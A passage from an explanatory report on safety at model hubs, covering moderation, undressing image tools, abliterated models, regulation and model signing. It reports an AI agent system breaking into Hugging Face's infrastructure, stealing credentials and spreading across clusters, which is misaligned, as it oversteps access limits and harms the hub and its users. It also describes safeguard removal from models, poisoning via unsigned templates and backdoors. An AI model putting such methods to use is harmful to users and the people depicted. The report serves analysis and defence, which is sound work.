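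Under the policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, the moderators can ask the owner for changes, lower the repository's ranking, add a "Not for All Audiences" tag, disable access, or suspend or close the account. In no-mad's *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member tells the owner of a Space, an app hosted on Hugging Face that lets visitors run a model in their browser, that its gallery breaks the rules. The owner could still open and edit the Space while it was offline to others, and the staff member promised to reinstate it after a fix. PyPI's quarantine is stricter because it stops the owner from changing anything.

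Hugging Face also offers gating, which makes visitors accept conditions before they can download a file. It is meant for models that have legitimate uses but should not be instantly available to everyone. Its weakness is that the repository's owner decides whether to use it and sets the conditions, as Audnai does for an abliterated GLM-5.3. Gating also does not stop visitors who accept the conditions from sharing the file.

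An uploader who disagrees with a decision can write to the company's legal address. The policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, then lets the uploader take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body under EU law. Copyright complaints follow a separate procedure, in which the complainant has 14 US business days to take legal action if the uploader files a valid objection.

No figures appear to be public for how many people moderate Hugging Face, how many reports they receive, how many models they remove or how long they take. PyPI publishes most of these numbers, although it has only one full-time safety engineer. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting companies, except small ones, to report on their moderation at least once a year. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* lists the required contents, including notices received, items taken down and the error rate of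 automated systems. In comments to the Commission on the reporting templates, Hugging Face (2023) suggested that companies should also disclose their moderators' pay and working hours.

The company does publish some legal demands. By about August 2024, Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* (2024) included files named after the Pokémon Company, the New York Times, Stability AI and a Danish rights-holders' organisation. These few notices are weak evidence of the volume of other complaints, because most victims of fake nudes, unlike rights holders, don't have lawyers.

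### Image tools that undress people

In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published an audit of Spaces, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). It reports two measurements that are easy to confuse but come from different samples.

One measurement started with the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task, and used the language model GLM-5.2 to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output, typically with a stock filter for explicit pictures, and none checked the user's request or photograph. The result depends on GLM-5.2's reading of the code, and it would miss any filter run by an outside company's service that a Space sends requests to.

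The researchers also identified the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and tested nine of them by hand. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for a topless version in a plain six-word prompt. Seven produced one. The sample is small, but these are the models visitors are most likely to encounter, and the researchers used none of the tricks that can get around a refusal.

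Bouchaud and Semenzin also tried to measure demand by publishing image-editing Spaces that returned an error to every request and logged the text. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person pictured, and 6.7%, about 53 requests, concerned a minor. They consider 73% a lower bound because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual uses. The figure could also be too high. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing that identified users, so someone who reworded a failed request ten times would be counted ten times.

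Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of the requests. A moderator can search for adapters named after celebrities, but that would not help the private individuals who seem to be the usual targets. It is also unclear how many pictures showed real people, since some users may have uploaded AI-generated ones.

AI Forensics sent its findings to Hugging Face before publication and incorporated some of the company's feedback, but the report does not include a reply from the company. Responding to a 2025 Transformer investigation, Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and encouraged people to report anything they found. Relying on reports leaves much of the searching to outsiders, as at PyPI, but few organisations have as much to gain from finding undressing tools as security companies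 do from finding malware.

The hub could do this search itself. An update of 5 August to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether an app will produce such images, and the group has run it on Hugging Face Spaces. The tester knows what to ask for, unlike someone looking for a backdoor. False alarms are also a smaller problem than with malware. If seven in nine image editors really comply, and a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 98% of its alerts would be correct.

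Deciding how to respond to the alerts is harder. Asking a Space's author to add a filter is reasonable, since the Space runs on Hugging Face's machines and the filter stays in place. The same request makes little sense for weights, because anyone who downloads them can run them without the filter. To stop people from using the weights to undress others in images, a hub would have to remove most of the popular image editors, which people also use for harmless edits such as cleaning up a background.

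### Models with the refusals removed

The policy on cyberattacks is more open to interpretation than the policy on sexual images. Hugging Face bans models *designed* for attacks, but a model that no longer refuses anything will help with an attack whether or not it was designed for one. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that the hub had more than 6,500 abliterated or uncensored models, about one in 450.

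In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai had published as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Audnai's other abliterated GLM-5.3 stayed up. The two may well behave alike, but only the removed one was named for offensive use, so the decision follows the wording of the policy. A different uploader's GLM-5.3 fork, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", also stayed up, although its creators say it generated working ransomware in tests. Leaving it up is hard to reconcile with the policy, though perhaps nobody had reported it. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

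People who publish such models, or the tools for making them, regard refusals as a restriction users never asked for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". He has a point about intent, because someone testing their own company's network defences needs help with the same techniques as a criminal does, and a model that refuses both is useless to the tester. His argument is weaker when a fork's own publisher uses ransomware to advertise it.

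Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the altered model to everyone is a different matter. The effect of a takedown depends on who would otherwise have downloaded the file. Anyone with the hardware to run GLM-5.3 can probably afford the roughly $1,200 it costs to remove its safeguards. A takedown would mostly stop people with less money and skill, who rent a machine by the hour and would not know how to alter a model. They are less likely to do serious damage with it, though GLM-5.3's ability to work for long stretches without help makes that less certain than it used to be.

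Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". Hugging Face presents the same uncertainty as a strength, and its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the tensions in each context and being open to discussion with the community. Judging each case takes a lot of time. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 6,500 models would take one moderator 1,625 hours, or about nine months, and uploaders would add more in that time.

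### Who has to check, and when

None of the main laws requires a hub to examine every model before publishing it. The laws differ in whom they hold responsible and what triggers their legal duties.

| Law | Who has to check | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The hub, for files that somebody reports | After a precise notice, with no fixed deadline |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Whoever offers the image or video system | Before offering it, since 2 December 2026 |
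| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The original developer, and very few modifiers | Before release and afterwards; the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Companies that sell products containing the software | Before sale, from 11 December 2027 |
| US law | The hub, for copyright and intimate images | After a notice, within 48 hours for intimate images |
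| Australian industry standard | The uploader, then the hub | Before upload, then once the hub learns of misuse |

The Digital Services Act has applied to all hosting services offered in the EU since February 2024. Hosts must give anyone an easy way to report illegal content, decide on each report and give the uploader reasons for any removal. A host is not liable for illegal files it does not know about, but a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge, and the host must then act promptly or risk liability. No authority may order a host to monitor everything it stores.

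A notice has this effect only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A notice about an adapter that produces nudes of a named woman would probably meet that condition. For a general image editor, the moderator would have to work out which law applies and whether the safeguards are good enough, and that seems to count as a detailed legal examination. The hub can therefore leave up the hardest cases with little risk.

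Online platforms must also run a complaints system and suspend users who repeatedly post illegal material. Organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from these extra duties, and the Python Software Foundation probably qualifies. The strictest rules, including regular risk assessments, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face, with 18 million registered users worldwide, is probably below that, although visitors without an account also count towards the threshold.

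Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise this design in *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of fake pornography of members of the European Parliament. They argue that it acts only after the harm, that it relies on victims to find and report the material, and that its strongest duties do not apply to the small sites that host most of it. They also want the EU's rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. Their evidence includes 50 affected members, but because they focus on websites that show or generate pictures, it does not show how many of the images came from models on a hub.

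The DSA has nevertheless brought Hugging Face to regulators' attention. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). On 30 July, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the Commission said it was examining them. Below the 45-million threshold, supervision falls mainly to the country where a company has its main EU establishment. Hugging Face has a French company in Paris, so Arcom may matter more to it than the Commission.

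*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) added a ban on nudification tools to the AI Act. The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A parallel clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

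Besides apps that advertise undressing, the ban covers systems whose design or abilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and repeatable, unless the provider has "reasonable and sufficient" safeguards, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Under that wording, many of the image-editing Spaces that AI Forensics examined seem at risk of being banned, since seven of the nine models complied with a plain request and hardly any Space had a filter. The Space's author, who may be a student with a weekend project, faces the most legal risk. The DSA also obliges Hugging Face to act once someone reports an illegal Space.

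The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as an interface. Henrik Alexandersson, a Swedish writer on internet freedom, points out in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026) that the Act's usual exemption for open-source systems does not apply to banned ones. He concludes that someone who modifies a model and supplies a finished undressing system can fall under the ban, but that it is not obvious whether sharing the weights alone does. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, makes the related criticism that the tools do not need to be apps.

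Guidelines may settle some of this, and a draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which suggests that it sees app stores and search engines as the main route to these tools. It sent none to Hugging Face. Enforcement was incomplete even against the obvious targets, since Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found most of the biggest nudifier sites still accessible in at least two EU countries that day.

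The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, apply to developers anywhere in the world who place these models on the EU market, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Publishers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

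The uploader, not the hub, is the provider. Of the EU laws covered here, this is the only one that requires anyone to test a model's behaviour in general, and it applies to a few dozen developers at most.

Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out how much that was, the limit is a third of a fixed threshold instead. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

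Almost no fork on Hugging Face comes near that line. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and since each token of further training on the same model costs roughly as much computing as before, a fine-tuner would need about 12 trillion more. A hobbyist who trains on ten million tokens, the length of about 75 novels, uses less than a millionth of that. Quantising, merging and abliterating a model take little computing as well. The rule measures effort, and removing a model's safeguards takes very little, so the people who publish abliterated forks acquire no duty to test them. (The ban on nudification tools has no such threshold, and one weekend's fine-tuning can be enough to break it.)

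The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and devices sold in the EU. Its main duties apply from December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026. Free software published outside any commercial activity is exempt. According to the law's preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository or package manager does not count as putting it on the market, which protects PyPI, npm and probably Hugging Face. Hugging Face's position is somewhat less certain because it also sells services built on the hub.

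The law makes the company that builds a product from these parts responsible for due diligence on every component, including free ones. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy, and face no fines. It is unclear whether weights alone count as software under this law, because its definition refers to computer code. A company that ships a product containing a model would still have to secure the product as a whole.

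**United States.** Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of what its users upload, and a host keeps this protection if it moderates. A hub can therefore leave an abliterated model online with little risk of a civil suit over the upload itself. The protection does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property or sex trafficking. A host can avoid copyright liability by removing a file after a valid notice. It must report apparent child abuse material it learns of, but it has no duty to search for it.

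Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues contrast this with the DSA, which sets no deadline. The duty applies to images, so it would cover a fake nude in a Space's gallery but not the model that produced it. It is less clear whether Section 230 protects a hub when a Space running on the hub's own machines generates the image, because the user supplies only the request and the photograph.

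Australia's rules come closest to making model hubs responsible specifically as model hubs. A standard in force since December 2024 defines a "model distribution platform" and requires each one to have rules against misuse, handle user reports and act when it learns that someone has used a model to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The regulator, eSafety, has applied the standard to Hugging Face. In November 2025 it announced that the company had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the hub to make such material, some of it depicting real children. All account holders must now take steps to minimise that risk in the models they upload. Hugging Face must enforce the term when it learns of a breach, or face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

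The uploader is thus responsible for checking a model before upload. A careful publisher can filter the training data or test the model for this kind of output, but someone who sets out to make an abusive model will ignore the term. In practice, the term gives the hub a clear reason to remove the model afterwards.

The definition can also cover sites whose operators do not consider them model hubs. In emails from 2025, included in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), the regulator told GitHub that it was a model distribution platform and asked about copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model whose training data had included child abuse material. GitHub objected that it blocks ordinary uploads larger than 100 MiB and was not designed for sharing models. eSafety answered that making models available need only be one of a site's purposes, and that a site can be poorly suited to an activity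 without forbidding it. GitHub still disagreed in its next reply, arguing that it could not detect misuse of models it does not run, which is also true of any hub whose users download the weights.

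## Signing models and recording where they came from

Scanners and behavioural tests can't show who made a model. Most people who download one rely on the account name on its page and trust the hub to serve the files that the account's owner uploaded. Signing lets them check who published the files and whether the files have changed since. The publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to the files, and the downloader's computer can verify it, usually within minutes, without running the model.

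The main scheme for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer announced software that can sign a model in any file format. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format. OMS works with several kinds of key, but its developers recommend Sigstore, a public signing service that many open-source projects already use.

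### From files to a signature

The signing program first computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration. A hash is a checksum designed to resist forgery. The common method SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A matching hash therefore shows that a file is unchanged, but not who made it. A hash posted on the same page as the file offers little protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can also replace the hash.

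Hashing takes little time. At an assumed 1 GB a second, a 131 GB model takes just over two minutes. A model of 2.78 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about an hour and a half, and the program can shorten that by hashing several parts at once.

The program then writes the hashes into a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. The publisher signs this list instead of each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, someone could combine files from different releases and every signature would still be valid.

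A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but leave out the chat template and other small files, and it describes an attack through those unsigned files. Signing the whole release would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so because people treat templates as something to edit. A signature on a GGUF file covers the template inside it, but for a model in safetensors the publisher has to include the separate template file in the manifest.

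Next, the publisher signs the manifest. Traditional signing uses a private key that the publisher must keep secret for years, and anyone who steals it can sign anything with it. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, or the training system authenticates automatically. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a signing key to that identity.

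The signature proves that somebody in control of the account signed this manifest, but not that the signer made the model. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user downloads IBM's Granite model from Hugging Face and signs it with a personal login. Verification succeeds because the user tells the program to check for that login rather than for IBM.

Sigstore records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log. The entry shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, so people can still verify it after the certificate expires. The log also makes misuse of an identity visible. In an example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a rogue employee could not release a model in the company's name without leaving a public entry. But an unauthorised entry looks just like an authorised one, so somebody at the company has to watch the log.

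The downloader gives the verification program the files, the signature and the identity that should have signed them. The program checks the certificate and the log entry, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. In Red Hat's example, a user deletes one configuration file from the Granite model and verification fails. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends checking right after the download and again just before loading the model, in case someone has altered the files on the downloader's disk.

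The downloader also has to learn the expected identity from somewhere other than the repository. A company can publish its signing identity on its own website. When a hobbyist signs with an unfamiliar email address, the signature shows only that the same person signed this model and the previous one. That is still useful because a sudden change of identity is a reason to be suspicious.

A valid signature is no evidence that a model is safe. The Mir2k account could have put valid signatures on its trojans. A publisher can also sign a statement about a model, such as a benchmark score. The score may still be wrong, but the publisher cannot easily deny having claimed it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, expects downloaders to stop trusting publishers whose claims turn out to be false.

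### Fake publishers

HiddenLayer reports that the attacker behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake OpenAI model of May 2026, copied OpenAI's description of the real model almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an instruction to run a script. In under 18 hours the repository became the top trending one on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The attacker had almost certainly inflated both numbers, since 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Another account had six repositories with a nearly identical script, under names that borrowed from DeepSeek, Qwen and other well-known models.

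If OpenAI had signed the real model, a downloader who checked for OpenAI's signature would have detected the fake. But the victims were following instructions on the attacker's page, where the attacker could have added a signature under a similar-looking identity and a command to verify it. The function that fetched the malware was called `_verify_checksum_integrity`. Verification protects people only if they get the verification program and the expected identity from a source they already trust.

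The fake Qwen2 models of autumn 2026 targeted operators of the model-serving programs Xinference and GPUStack. Antipov (2026) reports the findings of the security company Pluto Security in a Russian news article, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*. An attacker published 31 repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small Qwen2 test models. If the operator had turned on trust_remote_code, the malicious code ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no model. It installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

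That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warns that the download count is not a count of infected servers, and the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000. Hugging Face's scanners missed the malware. After Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

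An operator who ran only models signed by publishers on an approved list would have refused all 31 without having to recognise the malware. But such a list also excludes most forks, since Qwen published only about 0.2% of the GGUF conversions of its models. The operator could add an intermediary such as Unsloth to the list, but would then have to trust its conversions too.

Account names can also change hands. Programs usually request a model by account name and model name. If an owner gives up an account and the hub lets someone else register the name, the same line of code fetches the new owner's files. A program that checked signatures would reject those files, because the new owner cannot sign as the previous one unless the previous owner's signing identity was an email address at a domain that has since expired. Anyone who buys that domain can receive its email and may be able to log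 in as the previous owner. PyPI accounts are exposed to the same attack, so PyPI now checks periodically for expired domains.

Signing does much less against someone who controls the publisher's computer or build system. The attacker who infected the axios maintainer's computer might have been able to sign as him, and the infected packages in the ChainDrop campaign carried valid proof of origin. Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO models, was already using trusted publishing and signed records when attackers compromised its PyPI package in 2024. The records did not prevent the attack, but Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that they helped responders trace the malicious activity during and after it.

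### When the hub itself is compromised

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes datasets, then took credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) attributes the attack to OpenAI's models.

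Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public model, dataset or Space. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that such findings are limited to the records the company examined. Ordinary users had no simple way to test the findings. If a publisher has signed a model, a downloader can check whether the hub's copy still matches what was signed, because an intruder at the hub does not control the publisher's signing identity.

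Signing removes the risk of a hub altering a model only for people who verify the signature on their own computers, though the Coalition for Secure AI describes that risk as "completely eliminated" by signing. A badge on the model's page offers no protection against an intruder who can edit the page. The intruder could also delete the signature, and the model would then look like any other unsigned one. To notice, the downloader has to know that this publisher normally signs.

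### Recording how a model was made

A signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not how it was made. A provenance record adds that. For a software package, the build system can sign a statement that identifies the source code, the build instructions and the resulting file. If the project supports reproducible builds, anyone can check the record by compiling the same source code and confirming that the result is identical to the published file.

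For a model, the equivalent record would list the training data, the code and settings, and any parent model. OMS signature files have a place reserved for these details, but in June 2025 its developers described support for them as future work. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites two other formats, a draft internet standard for records that run from training data to a model's output, and CycloneDX, an existing standard for listing a model's components. A standard format makes records easier to compare and search, but whoever fills one in can still make mistakes or lie.

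Repeating a training run to confirm a model's record costs far more than repeating a software build, which often takes minutes. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a run on the scale of Qwen3's, and most publishers keep their training data private.

Even someone with the money and data to repeat a training run would probably get different weights. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In the 32-bit number format often used for training, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and adding 1 afterwards gives 1. The usual differences are much smaller, but they accumulate because every training step builds on the one before. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but the result may still depend on the hardware.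 Someone who repeats a cheap fine-tune will probably get a similar model with different hashes, and a backdoor could account for some of the difference.

A publisher who cannot release a dataset can still commit to its contents. The publisher hashes every file, sorts the hashes, and then hashes them in pairs repeatedly until a single hash remains, which goes into the signed record. To show later that a particular file was in a dataset of a million, the publisher reveals about 20 hashes, which are enough to recompute the final one. To show that a file was absent, the publisher reveals the hashes that would come just before and after it in the sorted list. The method recognises only exact copies, so it would miss a photograph saved again in another format. It also cannot show that the training run used this dataset and nothing else.

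A model can have a backdoor even if its provenance record is accurate. A company could plant one through the random numbers that training starts from, as in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, and a record of only the code and data would not show it. The record would also have to show where the random numbers came from, for example a public source that the company could not influence.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a system may combine several models, adapters and prompt templates while it runs, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. One base model, 20 adapters and 10 templates make 200 combinations, if each uses one adapter and one template. Signing all 31 parts is easy, but the combination a user runs may never have been signed or tested.

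The original publisher's signature does not cover a quantised copy, because the hashes differ. The uploader can sign the copy, but that signature only identifies the uploader. A useful provenance record would also give the original's hash, the conversion tool's version and the settings. Since many conversion methods involve no randomness, anyone with those details could often repeat the conversion and compare the files. That would take far less work than searching the copy for a backdoor, although any backdoor in the original would remain. Records linking forks to their parents could also save testers some work.

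### How many publishers sign

Package registries are well ahead of most model hubs. They have concentrated on trusted publishing, which uses short-lived credentials, and on attestations, which are signed statements about how a file was published. In the table, NGC is Nvidia's catalogue of models and software, and Kaggle is Google's data-science site.

| Site | What publishers can use | Reported use |
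|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Trusted publishing | More than 50,000 projects, more than 20% of files uploaded in 2025 |
| PyPI | Attestations | 17% of uploads in 2025 |
| npm | Trusted publishing and attestations | No official figure |
| NGC | OMS signatures | Every Nvidia model published since March 2025 |
| Kaggle | OMS signing during upload | Prototype |
| Hugging Face | Signed commits, and trusted publishing since June 2026 | No official figure |

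The PyPI figures come from PyPI's review of 2025. The 50,000 projects that use trusted publishing are only about 5% of the number on PyPI in November 2026, but they produce over a fifth of the uploads, so projects that release often are more likely to have switched to it. Attestations spread largely because they need no extra effort. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce them by default. By late 2024, publishers had uploaded about 20,000 attestations in all. In 2025, 17% of 3.9 million files had attestations, or roughly 660,000 files.

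Before that, PyPI accepted signatures made with PGP, an older method in which authors manage their own keys. When its staff reviewed these signatures, they found that neither PyPI nor its users could verify many of them (PyPI, 2024). PyPI now checks each attestation during upload and refuses any it cannot verify.

An npm package can have up to ten trusted publishers. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, any added since 3 September 2026 can by default only place new versions in a waiting queue, and the maintainer has to allow direct publishing separately. An attacker who takes over the build system of a project on this default setting therefore still needs a maintainer's approval to publish.

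Nvidia can sign everything it publishes on NGC because it controls both the models and the catalogue. It puts a badge on the page of each signed model, and users can list signed versions from the command line. In the Kaggle prototype that OpenSSF describes, authors upload models with their usual tools and the site signs the files in the background. This takes authors as little effort as PyPI's attestations, and that ease is probably the best hope of getting hobbyists' models signed. But a signature added during the upload cannot be used to detect changes made between the end of training and the upload.

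Hugging Face has no equivalent for all its models. A publisher can put an OMS signature file in a repository beside the weights, but there appears to be no public count of how many do. Hugging Face itself offers an older feature, signed commits, which lets people prove that they made a particular change. Git, the system that stores the changes, accepts whatever author name a user types. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* gives the example of a user who commits files as Elon Musk, and the commit links to Musk's profile. To prevent this, a publisher can sign commits with a personal key and add the public half of the key to their Hugging Face account. The site then marks the commits "Verified".

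GPG signing on Hugging Face is optional, and the signatures are hard to check independently. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user complained that some publishers' public keys cannot be found outside the site, so a check on the user's own computer gives a different result from the web page. A Hugging Face employee replied that the company had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for it. PyPI's old PGP signatures had much the same weakness. The "Verified" label also depends on the security of the account, since an attacker who took it over could presumably add a new key.

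Hugging Face added trusted publishing, modelled on the versions at npm and PyPI, on 8 June 2026 (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). The owner of a repository names the outside build system that may upload to it, and can limit uploads to one branch and one set of build instructions. The build system receives a token that works for an hour and only for that repository (Hugging Face, *Trusted Publishers*). An ordinary token works until its owner revokes it, which is why stolen ones are so useful to attackers.

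Trusted publishing at Hugging Face makes it harder to upload with a stolen credential, but the documentation describes no attestation for downloaders to check. Hugging Face attributes these uploads to a system user and includes a reference to the build system that made them, so downloaders still rely on its records. Trusted publishing also suits software better than models, because a package usually comes from an automated build on a service such as GitHub, whereas a hobbyist may fine-tune a model on a home computer and upload it by hand.

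### Signatures that nobody checks

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that open models carry serious supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. An attacker may replace a model with malware, or a publisher may train one on poisoned or restricted data or with vulnerable software. The paper proposes that publishers use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove properties of the datasets used to train them. Mihai Maruseac, a co-author, also leads the OMS project.

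A signature only helps downloaders who check it, and few people are likely to type a verification command for every model they try. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers such as Nvidia sign their models, but that checking at download is still manual. Companies can automate the check with a Sigstore add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The add-on verifies a model's signature before the program using it starts, but an administrator has to mark the programs that need the check. Red Hat ships the add-on in one of its products.

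A hub could also verify signatures for everyone, as PyPI does with attestations. This would catch damaged or badly signed uploads with almost no effort from users, but it would not protect them if the hub itself were compromised. The hub would also need to know which identity to expect for each account.

Signatures can help people who never verify them, as long as someone else does and warns them. Suppose one downloader in a thousand checks. If an intruder replaces a signed model on the hub, there is an even chance that someone will notice within about 700 downloads. A popular model reaches that number quickly. But most models on Hugging Face have never reached 200 downloads, and after 200 the chance that anyone has checked is about 18%.

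## What publishers, hubs, scanner companies and users gain from checking

Verifying a signature or reading up on a scanner's warning takes a few minutes. Few downloaders do either, partly because whoever checks a model does all the work but gets only a small part of the benefit.

If one model in 4,000 is malicious, about the rate that JFrog's 2025 count implies, and an infection costs its victim $2,000, each downloader faces an expected loss of 50 cents. A 15-minute check that always caught the malware would cost $25 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, so skipping it is reasonable. But if 1,000 people are about to download the model and the first of them publishes the result, the same $25 check avoids expected losses of $500. The check is worth making once more than 50 people will use the result, but no individual downloader has a reason to make it for the others.

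Economists call a finding like this a public good. Any number of people can use it without using it up, and nobody can easily charge for it once it is public, so people left to themselves produce too little of it. The work still gets done when one party gains enough to cover the whole cost, or when a company gives the finding away to help sell something else.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. A car maker can improve the brakes for far less than a million drivers would spend doing it themselves, but only the driver can slow down in the rain. By this argument, the duty to check a model should fall on different parties for different harms. A hub can scan a file once for everyone who will download it, and a developer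 can test a model before release for much less than its users would spend testing it separately, but only the user knows what the model will be used for.

The party that could most easily prevent a harm often loses little when it happens, which explains much of how publishers, hubs and scanner companies behave.

### What a bad upload costs its publisher

A company such as Alibaba releases open models to win developers and, presumably, customers for its cloud services. It pays for training and testing, and a faulty model could damage its reputation. It loses much less from a bad fork, which is published under somebody else's account, although the fork's name usually contains the original's.

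Most fork publishers are individuals. Hugging Face doesn't charge them to upload public models or pay them for downloads. Their rewards are attention, a reputation and perhaps a job offer, and testing adds little to these. Quantising a model can take minutes of a person's time, while checking whether it still refuses harmful requests takes about an hour. Since tested and untested forks look much the same on the hub, the extra hour is unlikely to bring many more downloads. Testing may also reveal a fault that the publisher then has to fix or admit.

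A publisher who uploads malware from an anonymous account risks even less. The hub disables the repositories and closes the account, but the attacker can open another. ThreatRoundup recounts that the account used by the ARTEX agent published again under a new name within hours. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models put up more repositories within days of the first takedowns. That attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000, which is poor pay for weeks of skilled work but a good return on free accounts, especially if an AI agent does most of the work.

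Free pages also suit attackers who have no interest in models. On 2 December, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a campaign that steers people looking for cheats towards password-stealing malware. Because each page is free, the attacker loses little if almost all of them are ignored. The people who install the malware bear the loss, and the hub has to clean up.

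A hub could make abuse harder by asking new users for a payment card or making them wait. But it would also lose some of the hobbyists who upload most of the forks, and its business depends on having many users.

### How hubs and registries pay for checking

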